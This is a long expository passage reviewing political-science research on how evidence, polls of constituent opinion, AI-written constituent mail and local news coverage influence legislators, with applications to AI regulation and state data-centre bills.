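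Trust in scientists may be another reason for the gap. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around government, such as congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96 percent trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 percent of Republicans. 44 percent of Democrats trusted them completely, compared with 10 percent of Republicans. The Republicans in the survey still trusted scientists more than Republican voters did. Since American scientists are mostly Democrats, they may also study questions that interest Democrats, which would leave Republicans with less research to cite.

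### When evidence moves politicians

Together, these studies suggest that evidence changes politicians most when they have no strong views on the subject, the parties do not disagree about it, and they can act on it easily. Reminder letters met all three conditions, and cosponsoring the veterans' bills in Zelizer's first experiment mostly did. None of the studies varied all three conditions, so this inference rests on comparing studies that also differ in country, method and outcome.

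In Denmark, the labels "public" and "private" misled councillors about road maintenance, even though it is less political there than schooling. The wider dispute over private provision was enough to mislead them, so conflict should not be judged by subject alone.

The same could happen with AI. Many legislators have little experience of the technology and may have only weak views on it, but they often have strong views on regulating business. Suppose researchers find that AI companies' own safety tests miss serious faults. The finding is technical, but it favours government oversight, so a legislator who distrusts regulation has a reason unrelated to AI to doubt it, and one who already wants regulation has a similar reason to accept it without checking the researchers' methods.

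It is harder to tell whether party conflict over AI is low. In the 2021 email experiment, offices of both parties engaged with messages about AI, but they may not trust the same sources. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that computer science is among the fields where the two sides' citations overlap least. They cited the same papers only 20 to 25 percent as often as would be expected if party played no role, compared with about half in economics. The congressional data end with the Congress that sat in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT, and computer science covers much more than AI. The figure therefore gives reason to doubt that the two sides share evidence on AI, but it does not measure how much they share.

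The papers that both parties cite tend to be older and more prominent in their field, and are less likely to be preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Much AI research appears first as a preprint and concerns systems that developers replace within months. If agreement between the parties depends on a finding becoming established, it may come too late to help with the system that prompted the research. The overlap also depends on the subject. Furnas observes in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers* that both parties cite some economists' work on taxes, but share much less research on more politically charged subjects, such as race and gender.

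How hard it is for a legislator to act depends on what researchers ask for. A legislator can request a briefing or cosponsor a bill for an official study of AI risk without much expense or opposition. A law that makes companies delay or withdraw a profitable model would need a majority, and it would cost those companies a lot of money, which they can afford to lobby against. The Brazilian result is more relevant to officials who can act alone, such as a governor who could order state agencies to test AI systems before buying them.

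The form of the evidence matters too. Lee could give officials the experts' conclusion in one sentence. Researchers might be able to do this for a narrow technical claim, such as that people can easily remove a particular watermark. They cannot honestly do it for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, because experts disagree widely about that. Danish councillors misread tables that had only one right answer, and it is even easier for a legislator who dislikes a warning about AI risk to cite a qualified expert who disagrees with it.

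## Constituent opinion and the New Mexico experiment

Legislators also have to consider what their voters want. In Kingdon's interviews, constituents and fellow members ranked highest among the influences on votes. But members can follow voters only if they know what voters think, and on most bills few voters write or call. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested whether legislators vote differently when someone tells them what their constituents think.

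### A poll of every district

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature met in a special session to consider spending proposals from Governor Bill Richardson. Daniel Butler, then at Yale, and David Nickerson, then at Notre Dame, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and worked out the level of support in each district. They paired similar legislators and randomly chose one member of each pair to receive the results for their own district.

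Pairing helps when there are few people to randomise. New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so a simple lottery could easily have put most of the governor's allies in one group. This is much less likely when each legislator who receives the figures is paired with a similar one who does not.

Legislators who received their district's results were much more likely to vote in line with them. This experiment changed recorded votes, whereas the email trials measured clicks and Zelizer's briefings mainly affected cosponsorship.

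The effect appeared in districts where support for the governor's plan was relatively low. A plan to spend public money sounds popular, so many legislators may have assumed that their voters liked it. A legislator who guessed that 65 percent of the district was in favour, and planned to vote yes, would have no new reason to change that vote after learning that the true figure was 70 percent, but would have one if it was 45 percent. Butler and Nickerson had expected this pattern, which makes it more convincing than one found only by searching the data afterwards.

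The legislators may have responded to fear of scrutiny as well as to the information. A politician who receives a district poll from two university researchers also learns that somebody has measured local opinion and might compare it with the vote. An opponent could use the same figure in the next campaign. Fear of scrutiny would produce the same pattern, because only legislators in lukewarm districts would risk criticism by voting yes. For someone who wants to influence a legislature, the distinction matters mainly when deciding whether to publish a poll or share it privately.

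The experiment had few respondents per district and few legislators. If the respondents were spread evenly, each of the 70 House districts had about 153 of them, for a margin of error of about 8 points. That is enough to tell a popular proposal from an unpopular one, but not to say which side has the majority in a closely divided district. The small number of legislators is a bigger problem. In a simple comparison of 56 legislators with 56 others, a difference in voting could reach about 19 percentage points by chance alone. Looking only at low-support districts widens that margin, while pairing narrows it somewhat. An experiment of this size can detect only very large effects, and when it finds one, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

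### Whether the figures spread to colleagues

Some legislators in the control group may have heard their colleagues' poll results. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the experiment to allow for this. He assumed that information would pass mainly between legislators with similar ideologies. This is reasonable because the office-mates in Zelizer's study also tended to share a party, and a poll in one conservative district is some evidence of opinion in another.

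Coppock began by guessing the size of two effects, for example that receiving the figures directly lowers the chance of a vote for the bill by 25 percentage points and that exposure through like-minded colleagues lowers it by 15. He then removed these effects from the recorded votes. If the guess is right, the adjusted votes should be unrelated to which legislators the lottery selected to receive the figures. He repeated this for many pairs of guesses to find the pair most consistent with the data, and the range of pairs for which any remaining relationship could plausibly be due to chance.

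Coppock's first analysis suggested that the total effect was nearly twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had estimated. But he had made a coding error that treated all legislators as equally close in ideology. He published new estimates in a correction (Coppock, 2017), shown here as changes in the chance of voting for the bill.

| | First analysis, in points (95% range) | Corrected analysis, in points (95% range) |
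|---|---|---|
| Received the figures directly | −30 (−57.5 to 0) | −25 (−62.5 to 17.5) |
| Exposed through similar colleagues | −22.5 (−32.5 to −2.5) | −15 (−32.5 to 20) |

Coppock concluded that there was not enough evidence that indirect exposure changed anyone's vote, and that the experiment was too small to detect such an effect. The corrected range for the direct effect also includes zero. This does not refute Butler and Nickerson, because Coppock's model estimates two effects from the same few votes and depends on his assumption about who talks to whom. It does show that the evidence weakens quickly under a more demanding analysis. The New Mexico experiment could not have detected an effect as small as the 3.5 points that Zelizer estimated for office-mates.

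### How politicians misjudge their districts

Legislators often misjudge what their voters think, and a district poll can change a vote only when they do. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) compared politicians' estimates of local opinion with survey-based estimates of what voters thought. It used 11,803 estimates on nine issues, collected from 3,765 politicians in 2012 and 2014. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies.

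Republicans accounted for much of the error. To check whether they simply represented places where opinion was harder to judge, Broockman and Skovron compared politicians from the same district, and the difference between the parties remained. In an early version of the study, quoted in a Good Authority post, conservative politicians overestimated their constituents' conservatism by over 20 percentage points, and liberals typically overestimated it by several points. A follow-up survey found that politicians had apparently learned nothing from the election campaign that would correct the error.

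One explanation is that politicians judge opinion by the people they hear from. Broockman and Skovron found that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators, particularly Republican legislators. An office that counts every letter will still misjudge constituent opinion if one side writes more often.

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) report in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* that congressional staff make similar mistakes. In 2016 they asked senior staffers to estimate constituents' views on subjects such as raising the federal minimum wage and repealing the Affordable Care Act. Those who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more distorted views of public opinion. Staffers' own opinions also influenced their guesses. Only about a hundred people took part. The link with interest groups also may not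 be causal, since an aide's outlook may affect both the choice of contacts and the guess. Still, the result suggests that offices that ask interest groups for advice may also get a mistaken idea of what voters want.

Later research suggests that people's own views skew their estimates of public opinion more than a general conservative bias does. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Alexander Furnas described a large and persistent "false consensus effect" among people who work in and around government, who tend to believe that the public agrees with them. Trusting mainly partisan sources of information did not make the effect stronger.

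The New Mexico result fits false consensus better than a conservative bias. The effect appeared in districts where the plan was less popular. If legislators had assumed that voters were more conservative than they were, they would probably have underestimated support for new spending and been surprised in districts where the plan was popular. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship, so many members probably liked the plan and assumed that their voters did too. This is a guess about what they believed, and a bill with a different sponsor might have produced surprises in the other direction.

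### When legislators have to look up the figures

If politicians misjudge opinion and respond to accurate polls, giving every legislator access to polling should help. Kalla and Porter tried this in two field experiments, reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021). They invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard that showed their constituents' opinions, based on a large academic survey from 2016.

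Only 11 percent looked at the data in the first experiment and 2.3 percent in the second, according to a summary by PoliSciData, which publishes teaching materials for political science. The first figure is well above the click rate in the trial by Purtle and colleagues.

Legislators who opened the dashboard were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards. This finding is less certain than the low uptake, because it depends on the few who both opened the dashboard and answered questions about opinion. Those who chose to open it may also differ from those who didn't. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited avoids that problem, but makes any benefit hard to detect. If the dashboard reduced its users' average error by 10 points, the average for the whole invited group would improve by only 1.1 points if 11 percent used it, and by about 0.2 points if 2.3 percent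 did. The experiments therefore leave open whether politicians resist correction or too few of them saw the data.

The legislators may also have had reason to distrust the figures. The 2016 survey interviewed about 65,000 people nationwide, roughly a dozen for each state House district, so any estimate for one district had to rely on a statistical model. A politician who has spent ten years knocking on doors in a district could reasonably doubt a model's estimate of opinion there.

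The contrast with New Mexico probably reflects how the information was delivered as much as legislators' willingness to learn. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators the results for their own district on proposals they were about to vote on. Kalla and Porter offered general information that legislators had to look up themselves and that wasn't tied to a particular decision. The studies also measured different outcomes, votes in the first and legislators' beliefs about constituent opinion in the second. No experiment has varied only the delivery, for example by sending half of a group of legislators the figure for a coming vote and the other half a link to it.

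### Twenty-two phone calls

Voters can also tell legislators directly what they want. In Michigan in 2011, a coalition of health and school groups campaigned for a bill requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan (2015) describes an experiment that he and Rick Cole, a colleague at Michigan State University, built into the campaign. They randomly assigned state legislators to a control group or to one of three groups with a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents per legislator.

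A consulting firm telephoned voters in the chosen districts and read them a short script that described the bill and told the story of Matt Epling, a Michigan middle school student who had killed himself after high school students assaulted him in a hazing. If a voter agreed to support the bill, the firm immediately connected them to their legislator's office. The callers were real constituents, but most would probably not have called without the prompt.

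Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The number of calls made no detectable difference. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from voters so rarely that a handful of calls may be enough to influence them. That is plausible, but splitting Michigan's 148 legislators into four groups left too few in each to rule out a sizeable difference between the effects of 22 calls and 65.

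A poll is better evidence than calls of what most people prefer. A Michigan House district then had about 90,000 people, so 22 callers were about one in 4,000 of them, and the firm had connected only those who agreed to support the bill. A legislator who changed a vote because of the calls had learned almost nothing about average opinion. Calls are better evidence of what might make someone angry at the next election. These showed that some voters cared enough to speak to the office, and perhaps that an organised group was paying attention.

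These incentives can conflict. If 60 percent of a district mildly supports a bill and 5 percent strongly opposes it, a poll will show majority support, but most of the phone calls may come from opponents. Following the calls may be a sensible choice for a legislator seeking re-election, but it lets a small group outweigh the majority. This could easily happen with AI, where a company, union or advocacy group may find it easier to mobilise a few dozen people in each district than to change public opinion.

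Bergan expects calls to matter less on well-known, divisive issues. News outlets did not cover the bullying bill extensively, and the parties had not taken clear positions on it, although some Republicans saw it as a way of promoting gay rights. A state's first AI bill may resemble the bullying bill in both respects. In Congress, where offices get far more calls, staff are unlikely to notice 22 more.

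### What Americans think about AI, and what offices hear

National polls show widespread concern about AI. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, found that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (reported in Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

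Those are large majorities, and the agreement between the parties is unusual in American politics. But neither figure measures how AI ranks against the cost of living, health care or immigration. A voter can tell a pollster that AI might threaten human survival and then choose a candidate because of rent. The phrase "somewhat or very concerned" also covers both people who have worried about AI for years and people who had hardly thought about it until the pollster asked. Legislators who treat the 73 percent as voters demanding action will probably overestimate the political reward for passing a law, but those who ignore the figure may be unprepared if an accident makes the concern more urgent.

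The polls are also less useful for a particular vote than the New Mexico survey, in which Butler and Nickerson asked about specific proposals that legislators were about to consider. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might support mandatory safety tests or might distrust the government to run them, and the headline figure does not separate these views. A national sample of 1,000 adults also includes only two or three people from the average congressional district, so members can assume that their own voters are an exception.

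If the false consensus effect extends to AI, legislators who are relaxed about the technology will tend to think their voters are too, and worried legislators will tend to think the public supports strict laws. The studies by Broockman and Skovron and by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked about older issues, so they cannot show which mistake is more common on AI. Concern about AI crosses party lines, so party loyalty may be a poor guide to voters' views, and members of either party who rely on it could misjudge them.

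Much less is known about what voters tell their representatives about AI. Offices do not normally publish their tallies of calls and letters, and the totals for congressional email combine all subjects. The best-documented letters come from organised groups that release them. In June 2025, 260 state legislators from all fifty states signed a public letter urging Congress not to stop states from regulating AI. The letter is good evidence of what those legislators wanted, but little evidence of how many voters had written to them. Schiff's study of tweets, the closest thing to a record of the public's messages to Congress about AI, ended in 2019.

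The missing data would be fairly easy to collect. A group of offices could agree to publish weekly counts of messages about AI, separating calls from campaign emails and showing how many came from people in the district. Researchers could compare these counts with district polls to see who was contacting the offices. Without them, claims that offices are flooded with mail about AI, or that nobody writes about it, depend mostly on what members and aides choose to tell reporters.

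### Letters from GPT-3

Mail is useful as evidence of constituent opinion only if constituents sent it. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested how state legislators' offices responded to letters written by AI. They sent 32,398 emails, about five to each legislator, one every other day, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. They had first called about 30 offices in seven states to ask how much email they received, so that the letters would not look like spam.

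Undergraduates wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, then one of the most advanced language models, wrote the other half. The emails argued for liberal or conservative positions on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. (The headline names the wrong model, since OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the experiment.) The researchers randomly assigned the kinds of email each legislator received and counted the replies.

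Legislators' offices answered 17.3 percent of the human-written emails and 15.4 percent of the AI-written ones, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, or 11 percent in relative terms. With about 16,000 emails in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.8 points, so the gap is probably real. It is also small, at about 300 fewer replies to the AI-written emails.

The gap varied by issue. Kreps and Kriner write in a Brookings article that reply rates were almost identical on guns and health care, and somewhat higher for the AI-written emails on education, though chance could explain that difference. The human advantage must therefore have come from reproductive rights, policing and taxes. If each issue had an equal share of the emails, the gap on those three would have averaged nearly 4 points or more. Offices may have found GPT-3 less convincing on some subjects than on others, which the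 overall figure does not show.

Kreps and Kriner measured replies because they reasoned that a busy legislator would answer real constituents before a message that was clearly robotic. They concluded that offices found the AI's letters almost as credible as human ones. The reply rates do not fully support this conclusion. Many offices send a form letter to anyone who writes, and an aide who suspects a machine may still answer, because ignoring a real voter is a worse mistake than replying to a fake one. The experiment shows that the offices did not filter out AI-written mail, but not that they were unable to recognise it.

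Both kinds of constituent in the comparison were also invented. The students who wrote the letters were pretending to be voters, so 17.3 percent is not the reply rate for genuine mail. The experiment also did not measure what offices did with the letters after replying. A letter can get a polite answer without affecting a vote, and the study recorded neither votes nor any tallies that aides may have passed to their member.

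GPT-3 is much weaker than current models, which write better letters and can easily add local details, such as the name of a nearby school or a recent vote by the legislator. The small disadvantage Kreps and Kriner found has probably disappeared for anyone who takes a little care.

### What a letter is worth when writing is cheap

Fake mail does not require advanced AI. When the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, asked for comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, it received about 22 million. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted more than 7 million of them with simple software. Investigators could catch many fakes in campaigns like this because they contained the same sentences. A language model can make every letter different, which defeats that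 check and makes an organised campaign look like thousands of people writing on their own.

Writing a letter used to take effort, so a legislator's office could infer that someone who spent an hour writing about an AI bill probably cared about it. If a chatbot writes the letter in ten seconds, people who care only slightly can send one too, and someone who wants to create a false impression can send hundreds.

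Suppose an office receives 40 letters about an AI bill from real constituents, 30 in favour and 10 against. An opponent then generates 60 more letters against it under invented names. Support in the tally falls from 75 percent to 30 percent. If the aide accepts the count, one person has reversed the apparent opinion of the district. If the aide distrusts the letters and ignores them all, the 40 real constituents lose their say. The second outcome may do more damage in the long run, because suspicion alone can cause it, even when nobody has sent any fakes.

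It makes more sense for offices to check who sent a letter than how it was written. A constituent who struggles with English or has never written to a politician may use a chatbot to express a real opinion, and rejecting text that looks machine-written would favour people who already write well. An office can compare a name and address with the voter roll, although someone with a copy of the roll can use a real voter's name. Short calls to a random sample of writers would be harder to fool and would show the office roughly what share of its mail is genuine.

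The change may also shift attention to people the office can identify, such as visitors, donors, local business owners and lobbyists with familiar names. Staff already discount mass email campaigns, and doubt about individual letters would give them a reason to discount those too. That would be bad for AI policy, because the companies a bill would regulate can afford to send someone in person. A random-sample poll of the district is a partial remedy because it doesn't depend on who chooses to write in. Few offices pay for a poll on a single bill, so a university or newspaper would probably have to run it and, judging by Kalla and Porter's results, send the figure directly to the legislator before the vote.

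## News coverage, local media and legislators' attention

Legislative staff who doubt the mail their offices receive still read the news. A story can affect legislators directly, when they or their aides read it, or indirectly, when they notice voters talking about it. Both effects are hard to measure because editors choose stories that already interest readers and politicians. If a newspaper covers a planned data centre and the local senator then introduces a bill about it, the coverage may have prompted the bill, or residents may have complained to both the newspaper and the senator.

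### Three articles in a random week

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading news outlets to run some of their stories at randomly chosen times. They recruited 48 outlets, most of them small, and 33 took part in the main experiment. Building enough trust among competing newsrooms took nearly five years.

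Each round began with one of eleven broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate, water or energy production. Between two and five outlets volunteered to cover it together, agreed on a narrower subject and each planned an article. Within technology policy, for example, the subject might be what Uber drivers think of driverless cars. The journalists decided what to write, but the subject had to stay interesting for weeks, which ruled out breaking news.

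The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one. The outlets published their articles in that week and carried on as usual in the other. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between the two weeks in how much Americans posted on Twitter about the policy area. This pairs similar weeks, as the New Mexico experiment paired similar legislators. King and colleagues randomised weeks instead of places because anyone in the country can read an online article, so no region could serve as a control group.

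King and colleagues ran 35 rounds between October 2014 and March 2016. On the first day, posts about the policy area rose by 19.4 percent, or about 4,400 posts, and the effect faded to roughly zero by the sixth day. Over the week, about three extra articles produced 13,166 extra posts. King and colleagues call this a 62.7 percent increase, but they are comparing a week's extra posts with one average day's volume. Compared with the whole week's volume, the increase was 10.4 percent. The number of people posting also rose by 23.9 percent on the first day, so the increase did not come only from a few enthusiasts posting more. The balance of opinion moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction the articles favoured.

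That is a lot of discussion for three articles, but the experiment probably gave them favourable conditions, because the search for similar weeks tended to select quiet ones, when an article has less competition. The eleven policy areas did not include technology, and a story about AI might prompt less discussion in a week when a company releases a major model.

In their experiment, King and colleagues measured what the public said, but they did not test whether any politician noticed the extra posts or acted on them.

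### Whom members of Congress follow

In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) studied whether politicians' attention follows public discussion. They collected 651,116 tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014, along with tens of millions from the public, and identified 46 political issues, from the minimum wage to Ebola. They tested whether a rise in one group's attention to an issue predicted a rise in another group's over the following days.

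Members of Congress followed the public's attention to issues more than they led it, but they mainly responded to their own supporters. Barberá and colleagues defined supporters as people who followed at least three members of Congress from one party, and none from the other, on social media. When supporters' attention to an issue rose by 10 percentage points for a day, their party's members gave it about 3 extra points of attention in total over the next 15 days. The same rise among randomly chosen American users predicted about 2 extra points from Democrats and 1.5 from Republicans. Rises that large were also unlikely among the general public, who seldom discussed politics.

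Changes in the topics that 36 of the largest American news outlets tweeted about predicted later changes in the attention of members of Congress more strongly than the reverse. The outlets' attention also followed that of party supporters more closely than that of politicians.

Together with the results from King and colleagues, this suggests how a few articles could draw Congress's attention. The articles increased posting about equally among Democrats and Republicans, and some of those people presumably followed members of Congress. But Barberá and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking public posts to legislators' attention is only observational, as is Schiff's evidence on tweets about AI, so outside events may explain the pattern. Legislators who tweet about an issue also may not write a bill on it.

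In Kingdon's interviews, the media ranked low among influences on votes, and he doubted that they had much independent effect on what governments work on. Walgrave and Van Aelst, in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, quote his view that the media mostly report what government is already doing. He also thought they favour spectacular stories, which tend to come late in the policy process. This would be a particular problem for technical evidence. A newspaper is most likely to report that people can remove AI watermarks when a watermarking bill reaches a dramatic floor vote, but the bill is easiest to fix months earlier, in committee.

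### The same research in a newspaper and an email

Politicians might react to a news story because it tells them something new or because they know other people have seen it. The difference matters to a researcher with a finding to report, because if only the content counts, an email to the legislator should work as well as a newspaper article.

In 2015 Julie Sevenans, a political scientist at the University of Antwerp, tested whether media coverage makes politicians more likely to look at information. Her paper, *How Mass Media Attract Political Elites' Attention*, describes an experiment with 410 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Each politician saw three invented headlines, on housing, education and gender diversity, which named an expert body such as a university or research centre as the source. At random, the politician was told that the item was either a newspaper article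 or a personal email, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to look at the full text.

Politicians rated the newspaper version 0.59 points higher, and the average rating for all the items was about 6. The subject made a bigger difference, since the gender diversity item scored more than 0.59 points below the other two. News coverage therefore seems to give expert information a modest advantage, but not enough to interest politicians in a subject they consider unimportant.

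These ratings measure only intentions, and they look optimistic beside the trial by Purtle and colleagues, in which about 3 percent of state legislators clicked. In *What Draws Political Elites' Attention and Why*, Sevenans, Walgrave and Epping surveyed Belgian members of parliament right after they had seen news stories. They treat intention as one part of attention, alongside what politicians think about a story and what they do with it.

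Sevenans discusses two main reasons publicity itself might matter. Politicians may treat coverage as a sign of what voters care about, or they may see it as a chance to promote their party and attack another. The experiment cannot separate these motives. Editors also choose what newspapers publish, so some politicians may have taken publication as a sign that the research was worth reading.

Earlier surveys had found that opposition politicians respond more to the news than those in government. In the experiment, opposition politicians rated all the items about 0.6 points higher than government politicians did, but the newspaper version raised ratings by about the same amount in both groups. This suggests that opposition politicians follow the news mainly because its content is useful to them, since much of it concerns problems they can blame on the government. A story about officials failing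 to test AI systems would probably interest them for the same reason, whatever they thought about AI.

### Newspaper markets and district boundaries

Evidence that news coverage changes what legislators do comes from differences in how closely newspaper markets happen to match political districts. A newspaper has more reason to cover a member of Congress if most of its readers live in that member's district than if it sells across ten districts. Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, used this difference to estimate the effect of extra coverage that a member gets for reasons unrelated to their work.

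They call the fit congruence and calculate it in two steps. For each newspaper sold in an area, they multiply its share of local newspaper sales by the share of its readers who live in the district. They then add up the results:

congruence = sum of (share of local sales × share of the paper's readers in the district)

The earlier working paper, Snyder and Strömberg (2008), illustrates this with north-west Missouri. The St. Joseph News-Press had 93 percent of its readers in one congressional district, while the Kansas City Star had 18 percent there. In a hypothetical county where the News-Press has 70 percent of sales and the Star has 30 percent, congruence is 0.70 × 0.93 + 0.30 × 0.18, or about 0.7. In a second county with those sales shares reversed, it would be about 0.4, even though both counties have the same representative.

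Congruence is useful because newspaper markets and district boundaries are determined by different things. Newspapers sell around cities and towns, while mapmakers must equalise population and often want to protect a party or an incumbent. Snyder and Strömberg also checked what happened when new maps moved a county into a different district, which changed its congruence without changing its newspapers.

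The average newspaper published 170 more stories about the representative in a district with the highest possible congruence between district and newspaper market than in one with the lowest, according to the University of Chicago press release *Study: Local newspapers keep politicians accountable* (2010). Moving from the lowest to the highest congruence raised voters' chance of naming a House candidate by about 28 percentage points, roughly as much as moving from a grade-school education to some college. Congruence had no effect on whether they could name a senator or knew which party controlled the House, so these voters were not simply more interested in politics. The fit between districts and television markets had no detectable effect on whether voters could name a candidate.

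Members with more coverage also appeared more often as witnesses before congressional committees, usually to argue for local projects, and voted less strictly with their party. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat from a district with high congruence, testified 14 times in 1994 alone. Coverage could also hurt a member. Brooks lost his seat that year after supporting a crime bill that banned assault weapons, a position the Houston Chronicle covered extensively.

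Myers (2025) applied the same measure to state legislators between 2000 and 2022 in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*. To check that congruence predicts coverage, he searched 272 newspapers and found nearly a million articles about individual legislators. The table compares the effects of a one-standard-deviation difference in congruence, a fairly ordinary gap between districts. The House figures are scaled down from estimates in the 2008 working paper, which compare the lowest congruence with the highest.

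| | US House | State legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| Voters able to name a House candidate or their state legislator | 7 points more, from an average of 31% | 3 points more, from an average of 10% |
| Legislators' work | About 10% more appearances as hearing witnesses | 7% more bills sponsored, 8% fewer missed votes |
| Gap between the parties' voting records | 6% smaller | 5% smaller |

These effects are modest, and the evidence is weaker for federal spending. Snyder and Strömberg estimated that counties with the highest congruence received about 10 percent more federal spending than those with the lowest. When they used only changes in congruence caused by new district maps, the estimate fell to between 3 and 5 percent, and they could not clearly distinguish it from zero.

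The research shows that coverage makes legislators work harder for their districts, but not that it makes them learn more about difficult subjects. Snyder and Strömberg discuss an earlier study of 25 newspapers, which found that the policy work journalists most often reported was members' votes, stated positions and efforts to win benefits for their districts. A legislator can expect much more local coverage for opposing an unpopular building or securing a grant than for spending a month learning how to test an AI system.

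Coverage may also help most when voters already have clear opinions. Myers cites a working paper by Michael Auslen, which found that state legislators with more news coverage voted more often in line with their districts on abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. Few voters have clear opinions on a technical clause in an AI bill.

### What disappears with a local paper

When a local newspaper closes, the surviving papers usually cover a larger area. If the St. Joseph News-Press closed and all its readers in the hypothetical Missouri county switched to the Kansas City Star, congruence there would fall from about 0.7 to about 0.2. The Star would have little reason to replace the lost coverage of the local representative. Snyder and Strömberg warned in 2010 that such closures would probably leave voters less informed and politicians less accountable, including in city and county government.

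Their measure understates the problem in one respect, because congruence depends on each paper's share of sales and doesn't account for how many people read newspapers. If half the readers in a county cancelled their subscriptions, the county's congruence could stay the same, even though far fewer voters would see stories about their legislator.

Snyder and Strömberg compared areas with better and worse coverage, as did Myers. They did not measure what happened after particular newspapers closed, and online news may replace some of what a closed paper provided. The experiment by King and colleagues shows that small outlets can still start a wide discussion. But the articles in that experiment concerned national policy, and a national website is unlikely to report how one state senator voted in committee.

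Closures of local news outlets could do more harm in the states than in Congress, because most voters already know little about their state legislators. In the 2018 survey that Myers used, only 10 percent of people could name theirs. An AI bill in a state capital may get no coverage outside the specialist press, so legislators have little reason to expect voters to notice how they handled the evidence.

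### Data centres as local news

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, suit local journalism because each has neighbours and a planning application, and a large one may affect electricity bills and water supplies. This makes them a good case for studying whether local attention to AI leads to legislation.

The number of bills on data centres has risen quickly, and their content has changed. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new ones in state legislatures and Congress over twelve months. In his 2025 review of the previous few years, about 98 of 308 bills (32 percent) would have created or increased incentives for building data centres, compared with about 54 of 473 (11 percent) in the 2026 legislatures. The number of other bills roughly doubled, from about 210 to 420. The 2025 and 2026 sets may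 overlap, since some of the 2026 legislatures began meeting in early 2025, but that could not explain a change this large.

Bernard, who tracks these bills for an environmental justice group, writes that local fights reached the national media over the same period and that legislators listened to activists. But *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, June 2026) reported that state bills restricting data centres were struggling, while opponents of the centres were winning in towns and local councils.

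New York went further than most states. In June its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data centre permits, which would become the first statewide moratorium if the governor signed it (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). By December New York had a moratorium, but some lawmakers called it too weak. A bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to the governor, and many upstate residents wanted her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*).

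None of this shows that news coverage caused the bills, because a data centre proposal can prompt complaints, news stories and legislation all at once, and coverage often follows political action. *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session* (Davis, 2026) describes how New Mexico state representative Micaela Lara Cadena went on local radio to explain a moratorium bill that lawmakers were already planning for 2027. In Pennsylvania, residents from across the state filled the Capitol rotunda in June 2026 to support a three-year moratorium. The Altoona Mirror's *Residents call for Pa. data center moratorium* (2026) covered the rally, but the residents had organised before that story appeared.

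The rally may not have changed much either. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) studied almost 40 years of protest, public opinion and legislative agendas in four Western democracies. They found that legislators' attention followed public opinion, but that protest had an effect only on a few issues where it interacted with public priorities. Data centres could be such an issue because residents' complaints concern their own bills and land. This may also be why opponents did better in towns and councils, where officials decide on a particular site and live near the people objecting to it.

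Researchers could use congruence to test what the coverage contributed. They could take state legislative districts where a company has proposed a data centre and compare those that local newspapers cover well with those covered poorly. If coverage matters, legislators from the well-covered districts should sponsor more data centre bills, even when the proposed buildings are similar. Myers's data end in 2022, so the test would need newer circulation figures.

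### Electricity, water and AI risk

The campaign against data centres is mostly about the buildings rather than the AI inside them. Resistbot's *Pass a 3-Year Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, an open letter to governors and state legislatures, is typical. It argues for a pause because of electricity bills, water, noise, pollution, land use and public subsidies. The letter had only 263 signatures, so it is weak evidence of the cause's popularity, but it shows which reasons its author expected to persuade people.

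Bernard connects concern about data centres with AI in general because that concern grew alongside what he calls a broader AI backlash. The backlash may include worries about jobs, schools or copyright as well as AI risk. It is easier to see how activists might link these subjects than to show that a legislator did.

Legislators' attention could spread from data centres to AI risk. A member who sponsors a data centre bill has to meet the companies involved and learn something about why they need so much computing power. Colleagues may then treat that member as the person to ask about AI. Residents who want a quiet neighbourhood can also support the same data centre moratorium as people who want AI development to slow down. National polls show that many Americans are worried about AI for reasons unrelated to where they live.

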